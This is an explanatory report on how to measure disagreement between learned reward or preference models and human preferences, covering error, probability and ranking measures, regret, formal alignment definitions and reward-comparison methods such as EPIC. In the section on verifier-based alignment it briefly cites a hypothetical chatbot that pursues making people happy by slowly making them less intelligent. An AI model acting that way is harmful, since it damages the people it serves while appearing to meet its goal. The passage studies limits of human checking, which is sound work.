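# Measuring how far a learned model is from human preferences, for one person and for many

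## What is compared when a model is said to disagree with a person?

A learned preference model is a program that takes in an item, such as an answer to a question, a film or a photograph, and outputs a number meant to match the value a person would put on that item. Developers fit such models to records of human judgement and use them where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive. A streaming service can use one to rank films, and a company that builds a chat assistant can use one to train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Measuring how far the model's numbers are from a person's preferences requires specifying which numbers to compare, over which items and, where many people share the system, whose preferences.

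Let x be an input, which for a chat assistant is a prompt together with one possible answer. The human preference function h gives each input the value h(x) that one particular person puts on it. The learned predictor f gives each input a score f(x) of the same kind. People call f a reward model when it is learned from human feedback and used to train another model. The evaluation distribution is a probability distribution over inputs that sets how much each input counts when averaging the disagreement between f and h. It might be last month's user prompts with the answers the assistant gave, or the test set of a benchmark.

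A person asks an assistant for a packing list, and the assistant could give one of three answers. The value the person places on each answer and the predictor's score for it both run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Person's value h(x) | Predictor's score f(x) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The expected absolute difference is the average of |f(x) − h(x)| over the evaluation distribution. With equal weight on the three answers, it is 0.2. If the assistant gives answer A eight times in ten, and B and C once each, the average falls to 0.13. If further training makes it give C eight times in ten, and A and B once each, the average rises to 0.34, even though f and h are unchanged. The worst-case difference is 0.4. If only the order of the answers matters, f orders two of the three pairs correctly but puts C above B, where the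 person puts B above C.

All five figures are correct. To compute any one of them, an evaluator must choose what f and h output (a value, a ranking, a probability), how to score a gap at a single input or pair of inputs, and how to combine those gaps over inputs. With many users, each has their own h, and the evaluator must also choose how to combine gaps across users. A plain average lets small gaps for most users outweigh a large gap for a few.

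Published papers make these choices differently. In *Beyond RLHF* (2025), the target is an ideal language model, which gives a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so the comparison needs a distance between distributions. *SEAL* (2024) uses pairs of answers, and counts a pair as 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human chose and 0 if it does not. One reward model averaged 0.74 over the dataset, so it scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs. This average doesn't measure the size of the errors, because a pair counts as 0 whether the rejected answer scored slightly higher or much higher. The measure in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) does include size. It takes the absolute difference between the model's margin and the human's, where a margin is how much better one answer scores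 than the other. However, the human margin is latent, so it can't be observed directly.

### How preferences become data

Researchers see only a person's answers to questions, and the format of the questions determines how much the answers reveal about h. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a set of lecture slides, lists the usual formats: a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, a choice between two answers with or without the option of a tie, a thumb up or down, and a pick from several images. A comparison can also record how strongly the person prefers one answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced the ratings to a binary signal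 before training.

A rating estimates h(x) itself, on whatever scale the person uses. A single pairwise choice is much less informative because it shows only which of two values was larger at that moment. A ranking of several answers combines many pairwise choices in one response. A choice probability, the share of occasions on which the person picks a over b, is more informative than a single choice because it shows how close the decision was. Recovering the values from that share requires a rule that links the two.

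The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the person prefers a to b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(a) − h(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in value. If h(a) = 2 and h(b) = 1, the difference is 1 and the person picks a about 73% of the time. With no difference the person picks a 50% of the time, and with a difference of 3, about 95%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every value changes nothing, so values of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and the data can determine only the differences between values.

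Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of a more general model of noisy choice, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). Choice is random when β is zero, and approaches always taking the best option as β goes to infinity. Halving all the values and doubling β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the choices of a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully can look the same as those of a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. For rankings, the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the options and then the best of those that remain. If three options have values 2, 1 and 0, the probability that the person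 ranks them in order of value is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that these formats need not all reflect the same h. People sometimes choose A over B yet rate B higher, a pattern known as preference reversal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists this pattern among the reasons for doubting annotation data. An evaluator who compares f with ratings and one who compares it with choices may therefore be measuring distances to two different things.

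Most of the reward models in this report come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, usually by adjusting f until the Bradley–Terry formula, with f in place of h, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. The evaluation distribution matters so much in this field because this last step changes which answers the language model gives.

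### Distance and regret

In mathematics, a metric is a distance d that meets four conditions. It is never negative. It is zero between two functions exactly when they are the same function. The distance from f to h equals the distance from h to f. The distance from f to h is also never greater than the distance through a third function g, so d(f, h) ≤ d(f, g) + d(g, h). A pseudometric meets the same conditions except that two different functions may be at distance zero.

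That exception is useful for preferences. The functions h and h + 100 differ everywhere but lead to the same choices under Bradley–Terry, so there are good reasons to want the distance between them to be zero. Their expected absolute difference is 100. That measure is often still a pseudometric, but for a less useful reason, which is that differences between f and h don't count on inputs the evaluation distribution never produces.

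Regret is the true value lost by choosing what f rates best instead of what is best. In the packing-list example, f gives its top score to answer A, which is also the person's favourite, so the regret is zero even though the average gap is 0.2. If A is removed, f scores C above B, but C is worth 0.3 to the person and B is worth 0.5, so the regret is 0.2. If f's scores were the true values and someone used h to choose between B and C, the regret would be 0.3. Regret is therefore not a metric, because a metric has to be symmetric. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) applies the same idea to systems that act over many steps. There, regret is the return lost, under one reward function, by following the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for another.

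A regret of 0.2 was the worst possible result in the choice between B and C, because 0.2 was the most that could be lost. It looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but *STARC* (2023) argues for judging a loss relative to the total reward available.

### Whether there is a function to compare with

Everything so far assumes that h exists. The justification comes from economics, where von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert writes that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF.

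Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue most strongly that preferences can be incomplete, because some options are good in such different ways that a person can neither prefer one nor call them equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Improving either option slightly would break a tie, but a person may still be unable to rank these two after such an improvement. A function h that gives each option an ordinary number cannot represent this, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when asked, that preferences change as people learn and reflect, and that many preferences depend on what other people want.

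There is some evidence that the human choices reward models learn from are unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but one would expect stronger preferences to be more stable. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency pushes verdicts in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. But removing annotators also removes their views, so part of the shift could reflect a real difference of opinion between consistent and inconsistent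 annotators.

One can still measure the distance from f to a set of stated judgements, provided one specifies who gave them, when, in answer to what question, and with what options. h(x) is then a narrower quantity than the overall worth of x to the person, such as the rating this person gave when asked how well the answer followed the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that existing reward models already capture such narrow judgements, and that a single score is reasonable where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as in buying groceries or planning a trip. But they deny that such a score represents the person's preferences across contexts or over a long period.

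Unsteady answers don't necessarily defeat the reply either, since the target can be the probability of each choice instead of the single choice. However, measured disagreement with the recorded answers then has a minimum above zero. Suppose each answer is an independent draw, and ignore ties. A person who picks the same side with probability 0.8 will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This is the most favourable case, so even a perfect model of those ten people could match their recorded answers no more than about 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a 75% tendency to choose A can count as a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They worry that the percentage looks the same when the person has no view at all, or when the order of presentation produced the result. Only repeated questions with varied wording and order could separate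 these cases, and few preference datasets contain them.

### Definitions of alignment that already make the choices

Several formal definitions of an "aligned" AI system include a distance of this kind, usually with two small tolerances, ε and δ, whose meanings differ between papers.

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) represents human judgement with a verifier, a function that takes a whole sequence of world states and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A reward function is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the maximum reward produces acceptable sequences with probability at least 1 − δ. Human judgement is binary in this definition, every failure counts the same, and one verifier represents everybody. The sequences come from the optimised policy's own behaviour,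 which makes the test more demanding than one on a fixed dataset.

The binary output makes checking quick. By the paper's theorem, if a person reviews about 300 sequences drawn at random from a simulator, a policy that goes wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of showing no errors. This only works if the person can recognise a bad sequence. The paper's example of one they might miss is a chatbot that has the goal of making people happy and does so by slowly making them less intelligent.

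Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, its expected future social welfare is within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. So ε limits regret, and f need not resemble h at all as long as the decisions turn out well. The definition combines people's welfare using a power mean, a type of average that includes the ordinary mean and, at one extreme, the welfare of the worst-off person alone. The paper explicitly assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and constant over time, assumptions to which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object.

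*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a human and an AI system as agreeing on a task when, with probability above 1 − δ, their expectations of some quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε. The gap is absolute, each task has its own tolerance, and when there are more than two parties, every pair must agree. The quantity is the same function for both sides, though they can differ in what they know and believe about the state of the world. Comparing a human and a machine with different aims would require another measure.

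## How do absolute, squared, worst-case and ranking measures differ?

Standard measures can disagree about which of two models is better. One person values four answers to a question at h = (1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.0). Model 1 scores them (0.85, 0.9, 0.4, 0.0) and model 2 scores them (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0). Model 1's scores are closer to the person's values, with an average gap of 0.0625 against 0.275 for model 2. But model 1 scores the second-best answer highest, so choosing by its scores gives an answer worth 0.8 instead of 1.0, a regret of 0.2. Model 2 scores the first three answers too low but ranks all four correctly, so its regret is zero.

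### Measures of the size of the gap

The expected absolute difference, which statisticians call the mean absolute error, is

E|f(x) − h(x)|,

where E stands for the average over the evaluation distribution. It has the same units as h, so on a scale of one to five stars a result of 0.3 means that the model is off by 0.3 stars on average. If f and h both run from 0 to 1, it can't exceed 1. Inputs of probability zero aside, it is also a true metric. The triangle inequality holds at each input, since |f − h| ≤ |f − g| + |g − h|, and so it holds for the average. This has a practical use. If a developer replaces a reward model with a smaller copy that differs from it by 0.05 on average, the copy can be at most 0.05 further from the person than the original was.

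Mean absolute error doesn't account for the direction of errors. A model that scores every answer 0.1 too high has the same mean absolute error, 0.1, as one that scores some answers 0.1 too high and others 0.1 too low. The first model makes exactly the choices the person would make, but the second can reverse the person's ranking of any two answers whose values differ by less than 0.2. A model that scores three answers in four exactly right and the fourth wrong by 0.4 also has a mean absolute error of 0.1, though the fourth may be the only answer that matters.

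The mean squared error, E[(f(x) − h(x))²], is larger when the same total absolute error is concentrated in fewer cases. Four errors of 0.1 give 0.01, while one error of 0.4 and three of zero give 0.04. Squared units are hard to interpret, so people often report the square root. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that the root restores the original units and ranks models in the same order. The root is also a metric, unlike the squared error, which violates the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, which is more than the sum of the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 (1 + 1).

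When h(x) is a fixed number, absolute and squared error are both smallest when f equals h. When the evaluator has only noisy ratings, the two errors can be smallest at different scores. Suppose a person gives the same answer a rating of 1 on two occasions out of three and 0 on the third. The mean, 0.67, minimizes the expected squared error, while the median, 1, minimizes the expected absolute error.

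Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can mislead an evaluator. He simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset value and compared several forecasters. One knew how the values arose and always gave the true mean for the day. Another, the pessimist, said 0.05 every day. On absolute error the pessimist came out slightly ahead, with 0.96 against 0.97. On squared error the informed forecaster won easily, 5.07 to 7.61. The informed forecaster could have won on absolute error as well, with 0.86, by reporting the median instead of the mean, but nobody had said which one to report. Gneiting's advice is to announce the error measure in advance, or else to ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that suits it. For a preference model, the danger is a person who finds most answers dull and a few wonderful. Absolute error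 on that person's ratings can favour a model that never predicts enthusiasm. (The choice between mean and median returns in another form when the ratings come from different users.)

The largest error, max |f(x) − h(x)|, depends only on the worst input, but it gives a guarantee that no average can. If no error exceeds e, choosing the answer that f rates highest loses at most 2e, because f can overrate the answer it picks by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. Model 1's largest error is 0.15, so its regret can't be more than 0.3, and it is in fact 0.2. Model 2's largest error is 0.5, which gives a useless bound of 1.0, although its regret is zero. An evaluator can't determine the largest error from a sample. Ten thousand test answers give a decent estimate of an average, but the answer with the largest error may not be among them.

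### Measures on choice probabilities

Where the data are choices between two answers, the natural thing to compare is probabilities. Let p be the probability that the person picks a over b, and q the probability that the model gives to the same choice, usually by putting its scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The log loss on one recorded choice is −ln of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Averaged over many repetitions of the choice, it is

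−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The log loss equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on how variable the person's choices are. The two therefore rank models identically, but only the KL divergence is zero for a perfect model. If the person in the example chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, and each of the six pairs of answers counts equally, a perfect model would have a log loss of 0.648. Model 1 has a log loss of 0.650 and model 2 has 0.659. These differences look trivial because most of each log loss comes from the randomness in the person's choices.

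The log loss is strictly proper, which means that a model minimizes its expected loss only by giving the true probability. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, with no upper limit. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 1%, and 6.9 if it gave 0.1%. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so it isn't a metric. It is larger when the model predicts 99% and the true probability is 50% (1.61) than when the model predicts 50% and the true probability is 99% (0.64).

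Both measures are unaffected by changes that leave the choice probabilities the same, such as adding a constant to every score. They also change little when a model confuses one large gap in value with another, because the person picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. For the same reason, learning the size of such gaps takes many comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

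### Measures of order

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of inputs that f orders as h does. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, uses the same count in another form. For K items it is

τ = (C − D) / (K(K − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order under f and h, D is the number in opposite order, and the denominator is the number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is simply (τ + 1)/2, a rescaling that *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) uses to put τ on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the same pairs, then, τ contains no extra information.

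Reporting Kendall's τ instead of the share of pairs ordered correctly can make a result look different. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well 22 judge models rank answers by instruction-following, and reports a version of τ that adjusts for ties. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.133, and InternLM2-20B-Reward averages 0.040. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that the models order about 57% and 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

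Ranking measures need a rule for ties. *Beyond Time Shifts* skips pairs whose true scores are equal. Sriraman and Block count half an error when one function has a tie and the other doesn't. Under their rule, a model that gives everything the same score would be wrong on half the pairs, which seems right, since it is as good as guessing.

A pairwise accuracy figure means little without knowing how far apart the true rewards in each pair were. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) evaluates a reward model that scores camera images of a task in progress. The model isn't trained to predict exact values, so comparing its scores numerically with the true rewards makes no sense, and the paper instead tests whether it ranks images in the right order. Pairwise accuracy is above 80% where the true rewards differ by between 0.06 and 0.7. The paper also computes τ within each recorded attempt, on consecutive images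 only, and calls this the harder test because consecutive images have closer rewards.

Unreliable annotators also limit how accurately even a perfect model can predict recorded choices. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving each annotator their own β in the Boltzmann model and estimating it together with the values. β is 1 for a good annotator, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who deliberately picks the worse answer.

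Counting pairs doesn't measure the size of a mistake or whether it falls at the top or bottom of the list. A third model that scored the four answers (1.0, 0.8, 0.0, 0.4) would have the same pairwise accuracy as model 1, five pairs out of six, but its regret would be zero because its mistake is at the bottom. Weighting each pair by the difference in h accounts for size, and gives model 1 a score of 3.2 out of 3.4, or 0.94. But this requires numerical values for h, and avoiding them was much of the appeal of counting pairs. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which pairs a model gained or lost during training. The reward model in *SEAL* ordered 57% of pairs correctly before training on the preference data. Training raised its accuracy, but about 8% of the pairs went from right to wrong.

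Pearson correlation lies between the measures of order and the measures of size. It is the covariance of f and h divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = E[(f − mean f)(h − mean h)] / (sd f × sd h).

The Pearson correlation between f and h equals 1 whenever f is a straight-line function of h with positive slope. Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it, so using it is one way to remove irrelevant differences of scale. Unlike τ, it gives more weight to items far from the average, so it is poor at detecting mistakes among the best few answers. For example, Model 1 has a correlation of 0.973 with the person but picks the wrong answer.

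### The four answers under every measure

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.0625 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0081 | 0.1125 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.090 | 0.335 | 1 |
| Largest error | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Log loss on choices | 0.650 | 0.659 | 1 |
| KL divergence on choices | 0.0025 | 0.0110 | 1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 1 | 2 |
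| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.973 | 1 | 2 |
| Regret when choosing among all four | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

Model 1 has the lower log loss, which is a little surprising because log loss is computed from comparisons and model 1 gets one pair wrong. On that pair, model 2 has the smaller divergence. The person picks the best answer over the second-best 55% of the time, model 1 predicts 49%, and model 2 predicts 52%. But model 2 halves every difference in value, so it underestimates how decisive the person is on the other five pairs, and the errors there outweigh its advantage on the first.

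Model 2 does better on regret only because the task here is to pick the best answer. Suppose an assistant instead shows every answer that scores at least 0.6. The person would want to see the first two. The assistant shows exactly those if it uses model 1, and none if it uses model 2. Model 1 is also better for someone who reads the score as a forecast of how much they will like a film.

Sriraman and Block prove that neither squared error nor ranking error bounds the other. Multiplying h by a large constant keeps the order perfect, but the squared error grows without limit as the constant increases. They also construct a case where a few responses are excellent and the rest have nearly equal value, so a tiny random error in the scores is enough to shuffle the rest. If one response in ten is excellent, at least 20% of pairs come out in the wrong order, however small the squared error. These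 mistakes matter little because the shuffled responses are worth almost the same.

Sriraman and Block prefer the pairwise measure. They study best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, and multiplying the reward model's scores by a positive constant never changes the pick. They also doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only ever supply comparisons. This is a good argument where the scores are used only to select. But they also prove that if true values have no upper bound, even a tiny pairwise error puts no limit on how much expected value a selection method can lose. Whether pairwise accuracy predicts how well a language model turns out after training on the scores is a separate empirical question.

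### Judging a model and training it

The loss used to train a model can differ from the measure used to judge it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model's parameters in small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the loss needs a slope. Pairwise accuracy is flat almost everywhere, because a small change to the scores doesn't change the number of correct pairs until two scores cross, and then the number jumps. Developers therefore usually train reward models on the log loss and report pairwise accuracy. Reinforcement learning can work without a slope in the reward, so it can use ranking measures directly. *Beyond Time Shifts* uses it to train a model to rank generated audio and video, with a weighted sum of ranking measures as the reward, including τ and whether the model picked the right winner.

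Even when a measure has a slope, training on it may not be the best way to do well on it. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design*, using errors that differ in seriousness. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than a false alarm. A common practice is to give pneumonia cases a larger weight in the training loss, in this experiment 99 to 1. The alternative is to train with unweighted log loss and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. A predicted 2% chance of pneumonia becomes 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.98), or 67%, so the system reports pneumonia.

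They ran the comparison on 91,324 chest X-rays with a standard image network, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, with a vision transformer. They trained each version five times, and the figures are means over those runs. The weighted loss in the table is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise. Classification utility credits each correct decision with the weight of its class.

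| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, corrected afterwards | Utility, trained with weights | Utility, corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
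| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Correction after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven settings, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In six settings, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Decisions improved less, with utility rising in five settings and staying level in two. This is to be expected, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold between choosing one class and another.

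Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss determines both how the model should choose given what it knows and how much it gains by learning more. Weighting the loss gets the choice right but reduces the gain from learning. With weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction is 92% when the true chance of pneumonia is 10%, 99% when it is 50%, and 99.9% when it is 90%. A network that learned to tell a 50% case from a 90% case would hardly change its output, so learning the difference would barely reduce the weighted loss. It would reduce the unweighted loss more, and the weights can be applied after training.

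The correction is essential, since the unweighted model without it did worse than weighted training on both measures for pneumonia. The figures also use each run's best point on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are, though presumably to a similar degree. Autor and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out interactive settings and changes in the distribution of inputs, both of which are central to RLHF. They also tested classifiers, not reward models. For RLHF, the results still serve as a warning that a loss can describe a person's costs perfectly and be a poor one to train on.

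A measure of disagreement has a third use, which is choosing the data to train on. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* starts from the absolute gap between the human's margin and the model's,

M₁ = |(h(a) − h(b)) − (f(a) − f(b))|,

where a is the preferred answer. Here f is the score implied by a language model's own probabilities, so that an answer the model finds more likely scores higher. A large gap marks a pair from which the language model still has much to learn. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that always training on the pair with the largest gap needs less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random.

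In practice *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* puts a reward model r in place of the unobservable h, and then has to cope with the reward model's mistakes. In one example the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. The gap between the margins is 11.7, so M₁ would make this faulty pair a top priority. The paper instead subtracts one absolute margin from the other:

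M_AP = |r(a) − r(b)| − |f(a) − f(b)|.

This measure gives 0.7 for the faulty pair, below the dataset average of about 1.3. It is meant to find pairs where the reward model has a clear preference and the language model has hardly any.

Training on 40% of a preference dataset selected using M_AP (about 24,000 pairs), rather than on a random 40%, raised the win rates of two language models, one from the Llama family and one from Gemma, on two tests of open-ended answers. The gains were 2.5 and 6.2 points on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, and 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

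M_AP is no longer a distance, however, because it can be negative and is zero when the reward model and the language model hold equally strong and opposite preferences. This is deliberate, because the paper treats strong contradiction between the two models as a sign of a bad label. But the same contradiction appears when the language model is confidently wrong about a person's preference, so the pairs it most needs to learn from also rank lower.

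## When do two different scores express the same preferences?

In the example of the four answers, model 2 ranked them just as the person did but had larger errors than model 1 because it halved every value. Raw distances can be far more misleading. Let R be any score that isn't the same everywhere. Multiplying it by 100 changes no choice, but the gap between R and 100R is 99 times the size of R, and a larger multiplier makes the gap larger still. The scores 0.001R and −0.001R rank everything in opposite orders, but if R runs from 0 to 1, they never differ by more than 0.002. *STARC* uses both cases, R against cR and εR against −εR, to reject the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between reward functions. The expected absolute difference fails in the same way.

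An early formal definition of misalignment compared the utility that a human and an AI system would each get from the same policy. A forum commenter pointed out that the two could have the same best policy and still show non-zero misalignment just because their utilities had different standard deviations. They could also show zero misalignment on a policy that the AI system would never choose.

### A single choice

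Whether two scores express the same preferences depends on what the scores are used for. If a person only picks one item from a list, only the order matters, and any increasing transformation preserves it. If the person chooses between gambles, the spacing between scores matters too. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.6 and 0. Someone who goes by expected value prefers the middle answer to a coin flip between the other two, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. Squaring the values keeps the order but turns 0.6 into 0.36, which makes the coin flip better. A language model that samples its answers offers a gamble over answers, so judging its behavior requires comparing gambles.

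Two utility functions rank all gambles over a fixed set of options the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, U₂ = aU₁ + b with a > 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the multiple a also affects choice probabilities. Doubling the difference in value between two options from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the better one from 73% to 88%. An evaluator who wants to predict how consistently a person chooses should therefore keep the scale when comparing scores.

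For everyone else, the remedy is to standardise both functions before comparing them. One can subtract a constant so that some chosen option has value 0, then divide by the size of what remains. Pearson correlation already ignores scale and shift, and it gives a distance,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation. This Pearson distance runs from 0, for a perfect correlation, to 1, for exact opposites. Model 2 is at distance 0 from the person and model 1 is at 0.12.

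### Tasks with many steps

A reward function for a sequential task gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from a state s to a next state s′ by an action a. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each next state given the state and the action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with the reward t steps after the first multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's value J is its expected return. Two reward functions express the same preferences over behaviour if they rank all policies in the same order by J.

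Besides rescaling, there are two ways to change R without changing that order. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Entering a state earns its potential and leaving it costs the same amount, after discounting. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and so on down the line. Over an endless task only −Φ(s₀) survives, and no policy can affect the starting state. Designers use shaping to give hints, such as a small reward for moving closer to a goal. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state.

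The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. A reward of 1 for the first floor and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for each. Transitions that never happen have no weight in the average, so their rewards can be anything.

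Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. *STARC* builds on this theorem. But some reasonable preferences over behaviour may have no reward function. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* warns that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't guarantee one, because several of its assumptions fail in reinforcement learning.

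### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes shaping and scale but not S′-redistribution. It has two steps. The first is to canonicalise each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

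The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the evaluator chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The term with s′ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes a constant shift. The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which serves as the evaluation distribution here.

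In an example small enough to work by hand, a robot is either at its dock or in the kitchen. At each step it chooses Stay or Go, both of which always work. The discount factor is 0.5. The kitchen reward is 1 whenever the robot ends a step in the kitchen. The disguised reward is ten times the kitchen reward plus a shaping term, whose potential is 4 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock. The trip reward is 1 only when the robot goes from the dock to the kitchen.

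| Move | Kitchen reward | Disguised reward | Trip reward | Kitchen, canonical | Disguised, canonical | Trip, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 | −0.375 |
| Dock to kitchen | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen to dock | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.125 |

All averages here give states and buttons equal weight. The disguised reward averages 6 over moves from the dock, 2 over moves from the kitchen, and 4 over all moves. The canonical value of going from dock to kitchen is therefore 12 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 5. The canonical disguised reward is exactly ten times the canonical kitchen reward, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. The Pearson distance between the original rewards, before canonicalising, is 0.16.

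After canonicalising, the trip reward has a correlation of 0.45 with the kitchen reward and a distance of 0.53 from it. This difference is real, because the trip reward's best policy is to go back and forth, and a robot that does this from the dock gets a third less return under the kitchen reward than the best it could get.

Canonicalising can be unreliable because it uses rewards on transitions that may be impossible, such as pressing Stay and ending up in the other room, and a learned reward can be very wrong on inputs unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to reduce this problem. DARD also canonicalises and takes a Pearson distance, but draws the next states in the averages from the environment's dynamics instead of an arbitrary distribution. The paper reports that DARD reliably predicts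 how well policies trained on a reward perform, so long as the dynamics don't change much between evaluation and deployment.

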